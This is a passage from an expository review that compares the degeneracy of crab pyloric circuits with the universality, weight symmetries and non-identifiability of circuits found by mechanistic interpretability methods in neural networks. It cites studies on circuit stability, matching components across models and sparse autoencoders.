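They then looked for compensation by holding 29 conductances at the values of one working circuit and varying the other two. Across the whole posterior, almost all pairs of conductances were only weakly correlated. With the other 29 held constant, each pair had to stay within narrow limits and was often strongly correlated. This was clearest for two conductances in the same neuron. Repeating the analysis from 500 different circuits gave a similar pattern.

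One of these pairs is the A current, which lowers a neuron's voltage, and the H current, which raises it after inhibition. In all three model neurons, a larger A conductance went with a larger H conductance. Similarly, in earlier experiments, real PD and LP neurons increased their H current when researchers made them produce more of the A channel. The agreement is encouraging, but correlations in a population of models depend on assumptions that all the models share. *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool* reports a population of model neurons from the hippocampus in which the A and H currents were related only if the H channels lay on the cell's branches as well as its body. The pyloric models treat each neuron as a single compartment, so they can't represent where its channels lie.

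Gonçalves and colleagues also asked whether the solutions form one connected region or several separate islands. They picked two circuits with very different conductances whose rhythms both closely matched the crab's. An algorithm then looked for a path $\gamma$ from one to the other that made this quantity as small as possible:

$$\int_0^1 -\log p(\gamma(s) \mid x)\; \lVert \dot{\gamma}(s) \rVert \, ds$$

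Here $\gamma(s)$ is the combination of conductances at a fraction $s$ of the way along the path, and $\lVert \dot{\gamma}(s) \rVert$ measures how fast the conductances are changing there. Improbable combinations add a lot to the total, so the best path avoids them. The algorithm found a path along which the circuits kept the rhythm even though their conductances changed greatly. In principle, an animal could move gradually from one of these solutions to the other without losing its rhythm.

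The circuit tolerated movement along the path but not away from it. When Gonçalves and colleagues moved at right angles to the path, in the direction where the probability fell fastest, the rhythm broke down within 1/27 of the path's length. Researchers call the tolerated directions sloppy and the others stiff. In the example with $g_1 \times g_2 = 4$, raising $g_1$ by 10% and lowering $g_2$ by 9% from (2, 2) is a sloppy direction because the product barely changes. Raising both by 10% is a stiff direction because the product rises to 4.84.

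A path between two solutions does not prove that all solutions are connected. Researchers can test an estimated posterior by simulating parameter combinations drawn from it. This reveals combinations that don't work, but not working combinations that the estimate left out, and Gonçalves and colleagues warn that the method could miss an isolated region of solutions. The result also depends on the prior and the chosen features. The method becomes difficult beyond about 30 parameters. The pyloric model is already close to that limit, and even a small language model has millions of weights.

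### Perturbation as a test for hidden differences

A disturbance can expose differences between circuits that normally behave alike, so researchers can look for these differences without measuring conductances. They apply the same disturbance to several individuals, increase it step by step, and record when and how each individual's circuit fails.

Two circuits that respond identically to one disturbance may still differ internally, and another disturbance can reveal the difference. Suppose the earlier circuits (1, 4) and (4, 1) each work only if the product is between 3 and 5. A drug that halves $g_1$ reduces both products to 2, so both circuits fail. A drug that subtracts 0.5 from $g_1$ reduces the first product to 2 and the second to 3.5, so only the first circuit fails.

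Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, tested pyloric circuits from 15 crabs with acid and base. Starting at pH 7.8, they changed the pH of the salt water around each circuit by about half a unit every 15 minutes, down to 5.5 or up to 10.4, then let the circuit recover and went in the other direction. All 15 circuits started with a normal rhythm, and the rhythm was generally robust from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a roughly 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. This surprised the researchers, because many ion channels work quite differently at the two ends of that range.

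The crabs differed more at extreme pH. At pH 10.4, for example, one circuit had a slow, weak rhythm while another still had a strong one. At pH 5.5, 14 of the 15 circuits stopped firing, so that condition revealed little about how they differed. The same pH was more informative for the circuit that drives the heart, because only 6 of 15 preparations lost some of their rhythm. To distinguish circuits, a test has to be severe enough to disrupt some of them but not nearly all.

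Haley and colleagues consider it almost certain that the crabs responded differently because their conductances differed, but they did not measure the conductances. Part of the difference was already visible before the test, because preparations with a slow rhythm at normal pH also tended to be slow at extreme pH. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* found the same kind of variation in 346 undisturbed crab circuits, in which every measure of the rhythm varied more between animals than within one animal.

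An animal's history also complicates experiments with temperature. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* describes crabs that researchers warmed from 11 to 28°C. Their heart rhythms sped up, then "crashed" at temperatures that differed between animals, and recovered on cooling. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range* reports on crabs caught after the winter of 2011–2012, when the sea was 6 to 8°C warmer than usual. Their pyloric rhythm had a normal frequency at low temperatures but continued up to 36 or 37°C, far higher than the researchers had seen in earlier years. A difference in crash temperature between two crabs may therefore reflect where they have been living rather than a lasting difference in how their circuits produce the same behavior.

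Irregular rhythms are also hard to describe, because the usual measures, such as cycle length, may no longer be defined. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* deals with this by dividing recordings from 426 crabs into 94,844 stretches of 20 seconds and summarizing each by the intervals between impulses and the relative timing of two cell types, PD and LP. An algorithm placed similar stretches close together on a map, and the researchers labeled its regions by inspecting examples. About 57% of the stretches were regular. In some of the others, LP skipped bursts or fell silent while PD kept bursting.

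Even two circuits that fail in the same way may fail at different points. Cafaro and colleagues simulated neurons with 500 combinations of conductances at 20 levels of potassium. Some went through the same sequence of firing patterns but switched between them at different potassium levels. The researchers use the level at which a neuron switches as a measure of its resilience.

In a simulation, the researcher knows every conductance and can see which ones lead to failure. In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) simulated circuits of two neurons that inhibit each other and burst in turn, an arrangement that underlies rhythms such as breathing and walking. They made 750 model neurons and found that about half of the 281,625 possible pairs could produce a suitable rhythm with the right synaptic strengths. They analyzed 7,690 of these circuits,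 and in all of them each neuron began its burst almost exactly half a cycle after the other, although the conductances differed widely.

In each circuit they changed one of seven membrane conductances in one of the cells, in 15 steps down to zero and 15 steps up to double its value. They scored a circuit's stability in each direction as

$$\theta = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{i=1}^{15} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the timing between the cells is unchanged at step $i$, 0 if the rhythm has failed, and in between if the timing has shifted. A circuit that is unaffected throughout scores 1, and one that fails at the first step scores 0.

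Increasing the fast transient calcium conductance hardly affected most of the circuits. Reducing the H conductance disrupted most of them, because a cell needs the H current to recover from inhibition. Neither change revealed much about hidden differences, since most circuits responded to it in the same way. Reducing the slow calcium conductance revealed more, because the circuits' scores were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1.

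For each type of change, Onasch and Gjorgjieva then trained a classifier to distinguish the 20% most stable circuits from the 20% least stable, using their original conductances. Its accuracy ranged from 67% to 91%, depending on the change, compared with 50% for guessing. Circuits in which the altered cell had a large transient calcium conductance, for example, were more likely to fail when two of its potassium conductances decreased, but less likely when its H conductance decreased. Knowing which changes break a circuit therefore provides information about its unmeasured conductances. However, leaving out the 60% of circuits in the middle made the classification easier. The classifiers also predicted failures from known conductances, whereas a researcher with a real crab would have to infer the conductances from the failures.

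Working backwards is even harder when a disturbance changes several conductances at once, as heat and acid do. Onasch and Gjorgjieva found that nearly all of their circuits tolerated a reduced H conductance better when the A conductance also decreased. A second change can partly cancel the first, so a circuit that keeps working may contain two large changes that happen to balance.

Despite these differences, some findings about how circuits fail hold across a whole population. Fournier and colleagues multiplied the conductances in each of their 100 pyloric models by random factors between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, raising $\delta$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each step they tried 1,000 random changes to the membrane conductances and, separately, 1,000 to the synapses. Some models lost their rhythm at much smaller values of $\delta$ than others, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes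 in their membrane conductances than in their synapses.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a change to the membrane conductances altered 27 numbers at once and a change to the synapses altered only 7. Fournier and colleagues also made a more even comparison in two of the models by varying only two conductances at a time, between zero and double their values. The rhythm survived in 49% to 61% of that range for pairs of membrane conductances and in 62% to 94% for pairs of synapses. The membrane pairs were always sodium and the delayed rectifier, the two largest conductances in the cell, so the rhythm might have survived over more of the range with other pairs. Fournier and colleagues expect the result to hold for other rhythmic circuits, but they are less sure about circuits dominated by excitatory synapses, since all the synapses in the pyloric models are inhibitory.

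## Universality, and what counts as the same circuit

Crabs whose neurons have different conductances can have nearly the same rhythm, so neuroscientists have looked for claims that hold across a varied population. Separately trained networks can also have nearly the same accuracy, and many interpretability researchers have hoped that these networks differ less internally than crabs do.

### From convergent learning to a periodic table

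Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained an image classifier four times from different random starting weights. The four networks reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers asked whether the networks had learned largely the same features or radically different ones.

Li and colleagues recorded each unit's activity over a large set of images and correlated it with the activity of every unit in the same layer of another network. In the first layer, some units had a near-perfect counterpart, while the best match for others had a correlation of only about 0.3. Matches were generally closest in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Some got much worse when they allowed each unit only one partner. They suggested that one network might use six units to represent faces where another uses five, which leaves one unit without a partner even though the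 two groups carry the same information. They concluded that networks share some features but not others, and that groups of units often match better than single units.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality as one of three "speculative claims" about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found units that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in several types of image network, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They thought correlations like those of Li and colleagues were not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated without being the same feature. Better evidence would come from identifying the same features in several models, over several layers, and then showing that the weights connecting them have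 the same structure.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared this second case to biology in a world where every species had completely different organelles. They thought the study of circuits could continue even then, since each network could still have understandable circuits of its own. They also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer between models and others don't.

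### Strong and weak universality

The word "analogous" is imprecise. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles underlie what models learn, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

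Taken literally, strong universality is false if two models are trained alike and one has a circuit that the other lacks. But it is hard to show that the circuit is absent. A researcher may have looked for a feature in one unit when the second model spreads it over five. A defender of universality can also attribute a mismatch to some difference in training, though this is harder if the models differ only in their random seeds.

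Weak universality is harder to refute, because almost any two models share some principle if it is vague enough. For example, every model that can do IOI uses the names in the sentence to predict the next word. The claim becomes testable when researchers specify which circuits the principle allows. Chughtai and colleagues could do this for small networks trained on group operations, such as addition on a clock face, because the algorithm they proposed gives a complete list of possible circuits for each task. The networks differed in which of the listed circuits they learned, which was evidence against strong universality. Only a circuit outside the list would have been evidence against the weak form.

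Other researchers use the same two terms differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, separates algorithms from the representations that encode them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) distinguishes the terms by whether models converge regardless of their training conditions.

| Source | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | Models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits | Models share principles but implement them in different features and circuits |
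| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | Models' internal representations converge | Models' algorithms converge, though their representations may differ |
| *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* | All models converge on the same basic computations | Models converge on similar features given the same task, data and architecture |

Suppose two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds learn different features but the same algorithm. Under the definitions in the first two rows, this refutes the strong form but is consistent with the weak form. Under the definitions in the third row, it counts against the weak form, which predicts similar features under these conditions. From here on, "strong" and "weak" have the meanings Chughtai and colleagues gave them.

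Researchers can also disagree about whether a result is a counterexample. Earlier work found that small networks could learn different circuits for clock-face addition, which seemed to contradict universality, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports results suggesting that the hypothesis may still hold.

### Differences that change nothing

Some differences between networks have no effect on what they compute, so they can't be differences of mechanism. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

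$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 3x_2) \qquad y = 4h_1 - h_2$$

For the input (3, 1), the hidden units are 5 and 6, and the output is 4 × 5 − 6 = 14. Now exchange the two units, along with their outgoing weights:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + 3x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2) \qquad y = -h_1 + 4h_2$$

The hidden units are now 6 and 5, and the output is still 14. The two networks give the same output as each other for every input because they add the same two terms in different orders, even though all six weights have changed. Averaging the two networks weight by weight gives 16.5 for this input, so averaging can fail here as it did with the crabs' conductances.

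The same works for any number of units. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write it as

$$W_1' = P W_1 \qquad b_1' = P b_1 \qquad W_2' = W_2 P^\top$$

where $W_1$ and $b_1$ are the weights and constants going into the hidden units, $W_2$ holds the weights coming out, and $P$ is a matrix that reorders the units. Ten hidden units have 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orders.

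Because these units output $\max(0, \cdot)$, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the output the same. Similarly, the toy circuits with $g_1 \times g_2 = 4$ kept working when one conductance doubled and the other halved. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) includes this rescaling of weights in a list of such symmetries. The smoother units in GPT-2 don't allow it, but they can still be renumbered.

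Attention heads can also be rearranged or split without changing a layer's output. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't matter. Theus and colleagues point out that a head can also be split into two heads with the same attention pattern, for example with one carrying 30% of the original output and the other 70%. Two circuits can therefore have different numbers of heads and still compute the same thing.

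The residual stream can be rotated. Suppose the stream contains the vector (3, 4) and a later component reads it with the weights (2, 1), giving 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Rotating both by 90 degrees turns them into (−4, 3) and (−1, 2), which give 4 + 6 = 10 again. For any rotation matrix $Q$,

$$(xQ)(wQ)^\top = x\,QQ^\top w^\top = x w^\top$$

This rotation leaves the model's output unchanged only if, among other conditions, every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it is adjusted to match. According to *ARO* (2026), this includes the matrices that turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end. Rotating only one layer would break the model.

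The other conditions come from normalization, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by a measure of its length and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, or gain. A rotation preserves the length but interferes with the gains. If the gains are 2 and 1, and we ignore the division, the original component reads (6, 4) and gets 16, while the rotated one reads (−8, 3) and gets 14. Moving the gains into the reading weights before rotating fixes this. The weights (2, 1) become (4, 1), and both versions then give 16. *QuaRot* (2024) states the general result that rotating the model leaves its output unchanged once the gains are in the neighboring weights.

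GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. In the example, rotation changes this average from 3.5 to −0.5. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the subtraction makes the model treat the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from other directions. Researchers can avoid this by moving the subtraction into neighboring matrices, which leaves only RMSNorm.

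Without such rewriting, far fewer changes are allowed. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that the only changes allowed in a model with RMSNorm and sufficiently varied gains are renumbering the coordinates and flipping the sign of any of them. With LayerNorm, all the signs have to flip together. Sweeney applied allowed changes to seven models, and their outputs moved by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which is not an allowed change, moved its outputs by as much as 105.8.

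A claim about mechanism should therefore remain true after any of these changes. "Coordinate 17 represents plural subjects" fails this test because the same information could be in coordinate 203 with the opposite sign, while "some direction in the residual stream represents plural subjects" passes.

None of this shows that separately trained models are the same apart from a symmetry. Theus and colleagues used these symmetries to align separately trained GPT-2 models, then mixed their weights in different proportions. The mixtures performed about as well as the originals or slightly worse. Much of the apparent distance between the models therefore came from arbitrary choices of order and orientation. But two models could mix well and still differ in how they do a particular task. McCann makes the bolder proposal that separately trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams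 that differ by a random rotation.

### Four levels of sameness

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compares neurons across five seeds and distinguishes four things people might mean when they call two networks the same.

| Level | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Outputs for given inputs | Both models predict the same next token |
| Algorithm | The steps of the computation | Both models sort a list by the same method |
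| Representation | The information inside the models | Both models represent each token's position in the text |
| Implementation | The jobs of individual components | Both models have a head that repeats earlier sequences |

Models that compute the same function can use different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded six transformers to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the right sequence, and two count the numbers to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the models that sort from those that count.

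Two models can also share representations or components without using the same algorithm. Both may represent the position of every token, but only one may use that information for the task. Or both may have a head that does the same job but use its output differently later.

Gurnee and colleagues add that similarity at each level is usually a matter of degree. Two components can be exactly equivalent or only follow a similar general pattern. Strong universality requires closely matching representations and implementations, while weak universality can hold between models that share only their algorithms, or only a principle behind those algorithms.

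### Five ways to match components

A researcher with a circuit from one model also needs to know which parts of another model to compare it with. Trott proposes five axes along which components of different models might correspond. The inspiration comes from neurophysiologists, who group cells by their gene activity, function, timing and connections even though circuits vary between animals.

Two components must at least have the same function to count as the same. If a retrained GPT-2 small has a head that copies the right name to the output, that head is a candidate counterpart to the original's head 9 in layer 9, wherever it is in the network. "Function" has a narrower meaning here than in Gurnee and colleagues' list, where it can refer to the output of a whole network.

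Position helps a researcher find the counterpart. It can be absolute, such as layer 9, or relative, such as three quarters of the way through the network.

Development concerns when a component appears during training. Two heads that emerge after the same amount of text may have formed in response to the same regularity in that text, though similar timing doesn't prove it. Researchers can also use timing to choose which checkpoints of a new model to examine. In Trott's experiment on heads that attend to the previous token, the timing of the heads' emergence was more consistent across seeds than their position in the model.

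Relations are the connections between components. Two name-copying heads might look identical in isolation, but one could depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name while the other depends on something else. Since a circuit consists of components and their connections, comparing models on this axis comes closest to testing whether they have the same circuit.

Comparing configuration means checking whether components occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights or activations. This axis is the most affected by symmetry, because rotating the residual stream moves every direction without changing what the model does. Researchers therefore have to align the two models first or compare quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the angle between two directions.

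The induction head is Trott's best example of a component that matches on several axes. When a token has appeared before, this head finds what came after it the last time and makes the model more likely to predict that again. Researchers have found induction heads in models of various sizes, where they appear at similar relative depths and develop in similar ways. They also share a relation to another component, a head that attends to the previous token. These similarities cover four of the five axes, all except configuration.

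### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose one model detects the repeated name in layer 5 and copies the other name in layer 9, while a second model does the same in layers 3 and 7. The circuits match in function, algorithm and relations, but not in absolute position. It seems reasonable to call them the same circuit, because the residual stream can carry a result past several layers until a component reads it. The difference in position still matters in practice, because someone who disables name copying in the first model by ablating a head in layer 9 would have to find a different head to ablate in the second.

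Two circuits are harder to classify as the same or different when their heads match in position and attention but carry different signals. For example, corresponding heads in two models could both help later components choose between the names, with one head passing on the right name itself and the other passing on whether that name came first or second. Ablating the head would worsen both models' performance, so ablation alone might suggest that they share a mechanism.

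An interchange intervention could distinguish the two models. The researcher runs each model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but replaces the head's output with its output on "When Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". The correct name in the second sentence is Alice, the second name mentioned. If the first model's head passes on the name, that model should favor "Alice". If the second model's head passes on the order, that model should favor "John", the second name in the original sentence. The two models share a function and part of an implementation, but they differ in one step of the algorithm.

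Whether two models with different numbers of steps share an algorithm depends on how finely one describes them. One model might drop the repeated name in a single operation, while another first marks it as repeated and then suppresses it. Both collect the names, drop the repeated one and output the other, so they share an algorithm at that level of detail. If marking the name counts as a separate step, their algorithms differ. More components don't necessarily mean more steps, because several heads can share one step. Sun and Toneva note, citing Tigges and colleagues, that circuits in larger models can need more components even when the interpretation stays the same.

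Sun and Toneva make this dependence on detail part of their theory. The least detailed description has a single step from input to output, so any two models with the same behavior count as the same. The most detailed description includes every weight, so only models with identical weights match. For a useful comparison, researchers have to specify the intermediate steps that both models should share.

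Their experiment with lists suggests that sameness of algorithm can also be a matter of degree. For each pair of algorithms, they measured how well the two could be told apart from the models' hidden activity. A score of 1 means that they could not be told apart, and 0 means that they always could. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Two models that sort in opposite directions follow different procedures, but they have much more in common with each other than with a model that counts.

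## Several valid explanations of a single network

Suppose a researcher finds an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, retrains the model with a new seed, and finds a different circuit. The two models may work differently, or the search method might have returned two different circuits even if run twice on the original model. Neuroscientists ruled out measurement error as the main cause of the differences between crabs, and comparisons between neural networks need a similar check.

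A method can give different answers for one network because it is noisy, in which case more data or a more exact calculation should make the answers agree. It can also give different answers because several explanations meet the standards, and then more data won't help. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence could in principle determine a single value for it. In the earlier equation $x + y = 10$, for example, $x$ is not identifiable, however precisely we measure the sum.

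### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They used networks small enough that they could list and test the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

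An explanation in this sense has two parts. One is a circuit, the portion of the network where the computation happens. The other is an algorithm, here a series of logic gates such as AND and OR, together with a mapping that assigns 0 or 1 to levels of activity in particular neurons.

Researchers who start with the circuit remove everything outside it and check whether what remains still gives the network's answers. The circuit error is

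$$1 - \frac{\text{inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree}}{\text{all inputs tested}}$$

so a perfect circuit has an error of 0. They then interpret each neuron in the circuit as a gate. An interpretation is consistent if letting the neurons compute and then translating the result into 0s and 1s gives the same answer as translating first and then applying the gates.

Researchers who start with an algorithm look for neurons that could hold its intermediate results, then test the match with interchange interventions. A perfect match has an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, meaning every intervention changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

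The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. Starting from the algorithm, Méloux and colleagues tested only two of 56 candidate formulas for XOR. Both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different places altogether.

It may seem odd that one circuit can have several interpretations, so here is a smaller example with two hidden neurons:

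$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2 \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

$h_1$ and $h_2$ each compute OR if we count any activity above 0 as a 1, and AND if we count only the highest level as a 1. We can therefore call $h_1$ the OR gate and $h_2$ the AND gate, or the reverse. Both interpretations are consistent, because in both the output is 1 exactly when OR is 1 and AND is 0.

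An interchange intervention can tell these two apart. We run the network on (0, 1), but give $h_1$ the value 2 that it has on (1, 1). The output becomes 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, which counts as 1 because it is positive. If $h_1$ is the OR gate, this is correct, because OR was already 1 and the output should not change. If $h_1$ is the AND gate, the intervention has switched AND on and the output should have dropped to 0, so the second interpretation fails. In the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, however, both algorithms passed every interchange intervention.

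The totals somewhat overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm in two sets of neurons as two explanations, so the 159 matches involve only two algorithms. Their list of perfect circuits can also include the same circuit twice, with and without a connection that makes no difference. But the two algorithms that fit perfectly are conflicting accounts of what the network computes.

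They repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. There were fewer explanations when one network had to learn several gates at once, at least up to four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports more equivalent circuits in networks with wider hidden layers, and only a weak correlation between training methods that encourage sparsity and having a unique circuit.

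This is hard to extrapolate to language models, which are much larger than these networks but also have to do far more with their weights. Méloux and colleagues did test a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

They leave open whether having several valid explanations is a problem. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network, having several may be fine. It is more of a problem when comparing networks, since two researchers could study identical copies of one network, each find a perfect explanation, and conclude that the copies work differently.

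### Repeating an automatic search

Nobody can list all the circuits in GPT-2 small. In the usual way of drawing it, the model has about 32,500 connections between components, and any subset of them is a candidate circuit. Researchers use search algorithms instead, many of which start by scoring each connection $e$:

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $M_e(x)$ is the activity that the connection carries on a sentence $x$, $x'$ is an altered version of the sentence, and $Y$ is a measure of the output such as the logit difference. The score is therefore the effect of an interchange intervention on one connection. The algorithm averages the scores over many sentences and keeps the connections with the largest averages. Edge attribution patching, a popular family of methods, saves time by estimating the scores from gradients instead of carrying out each intervention.

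*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample and examines how much it varies. In GPT-2 small, a typical connection's exactly computed score varied between sentences by about half its average. When the scores were approximated by edge attribution patching, the variation often exceeded the average.

They then repeated the whole search on changed sets of sentences, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have 128 distinct connections in total, so their index is 72/128, or about 0.56.

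| Change to the sentences | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same sentences | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generating a new set | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling means randomly drawing a set of the same size from the original sentences, with repeats allowed. Such a set leaves out about 37% of the originals, which may be why resampling changed the circuits more than new sentences did. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if at least 100 resamplings give an average index above 0.8. Their own average was well below 0.8.

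Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. In one version of Llama 3.2, some variants of the method returned circuits with an index of only 0.07 to 0.09 relative to a typical circuit. However, the IOI circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 12 connections, so one or two different choices change the index a lot. Their outputs also differed from the full model's on about 70% or more of the inputs, so the differences between these circuits are weak evidence about whether a model has several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since some of it could be noise.

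In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on that question because their circuits are accurate. They searched GPT-2 small for an IOI circuit that works when all connections outside it are set to zero. Then they searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. The two circuits share 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. The researchers found similar pairs for eight other standard tasks, with accuracies above 91% and Jaccard indices of 5% to 11%.

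Each of the two circuits can do the task alone, but the second is not a complete backup for the first. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy dropped to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though over 90% of the second circuit's connections remained.

They also ran the search 20 times without the penalty, changing only its random starting point. The circuits had 987 connections on average, and only 20 appeared in every circuit. This is a strict requirement, though, because a connection that each run selects with 80% probability would appear in all 20 runs only about 1% of the time.

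The results depend heavily on the standard of success. A circuit of just three connections got 86.7% of the IOI sentences right, which suggests that choosing between two names is an easy test. Chen and colleagues also ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two different goals. When the circuit only had to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits had an index of 0.06. When it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest index was 0.34. The stricter goal narrowed the range of solutions, as stricter criteria did for model neurons.

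### Circuits found with different inputs

Two circuits from one model may share few connections and still carry out the same steps. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and changing how common the words were. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again, and should continue with the target. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text and added a mixed set as a control. They took three samples from each of these five conditions for each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits.

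The circuits at first seemed specialized. Those for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and many connections appeared in the circuits for only one band. If such connections did something specific to rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore started with the connections common to all bands, added those found for only one band, and measured

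$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other bands}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the same band}}$$

This was between 81% and 97%, depending on the model. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the models with more than 70 million weights, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers call the mismatch "phantom specialization".

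The complete circuits transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the common-word circuits mostly transferred better.

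A test that finds no difference might be unable to detect one. The circuit analysis was therefore tested on small transformers trained to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit analysis detected the difference in both structure and function. It could still have missed differences at particular positions in the text or between features inside a single component, because it treats each connection as a whole.

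Circuits found for different versions of a task can fail on each other's inputs when the versions differ in more than word frequency. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter. One variant of IOI has three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, then tested it on the other variants. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that both worked on the other variant's sentences, 86 had only one that did, and 7 had none.

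One of their tasks gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what is in one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item reproduced 93% of the full model's logit difference on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Finding the eighth item quite plausibly involves different steps from finding the first, while copying a rare word should involve the same steps as copying a common one. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other.

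Some of the failures that Rai and colleagues count could still come from the circuit search. They counted a failure only if it was larger than the variation they got by resampling the test sentences. Resampling accounts for noise in testing a circuit, but not for the possibility that a second search on the same variant would have found a circuit that transfers better.

They also found that a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. On a mixture of additions and box questions, the search returned one circuit that reproduced 92% of Llama-3.1-8B's logit difference on the additions and 70% on the box questions. A circuit found from the additions alone scored below zero on the box questions. A researcher who believed that the mixture was one task could not have discovered the mistake from the combined circuit's performance.

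### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of selecting heads and connections, researchers can look for features, the properties of the input that a network represents. Individual neurons are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to describe the first network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It takes an activation vector $h$ from the model and computes

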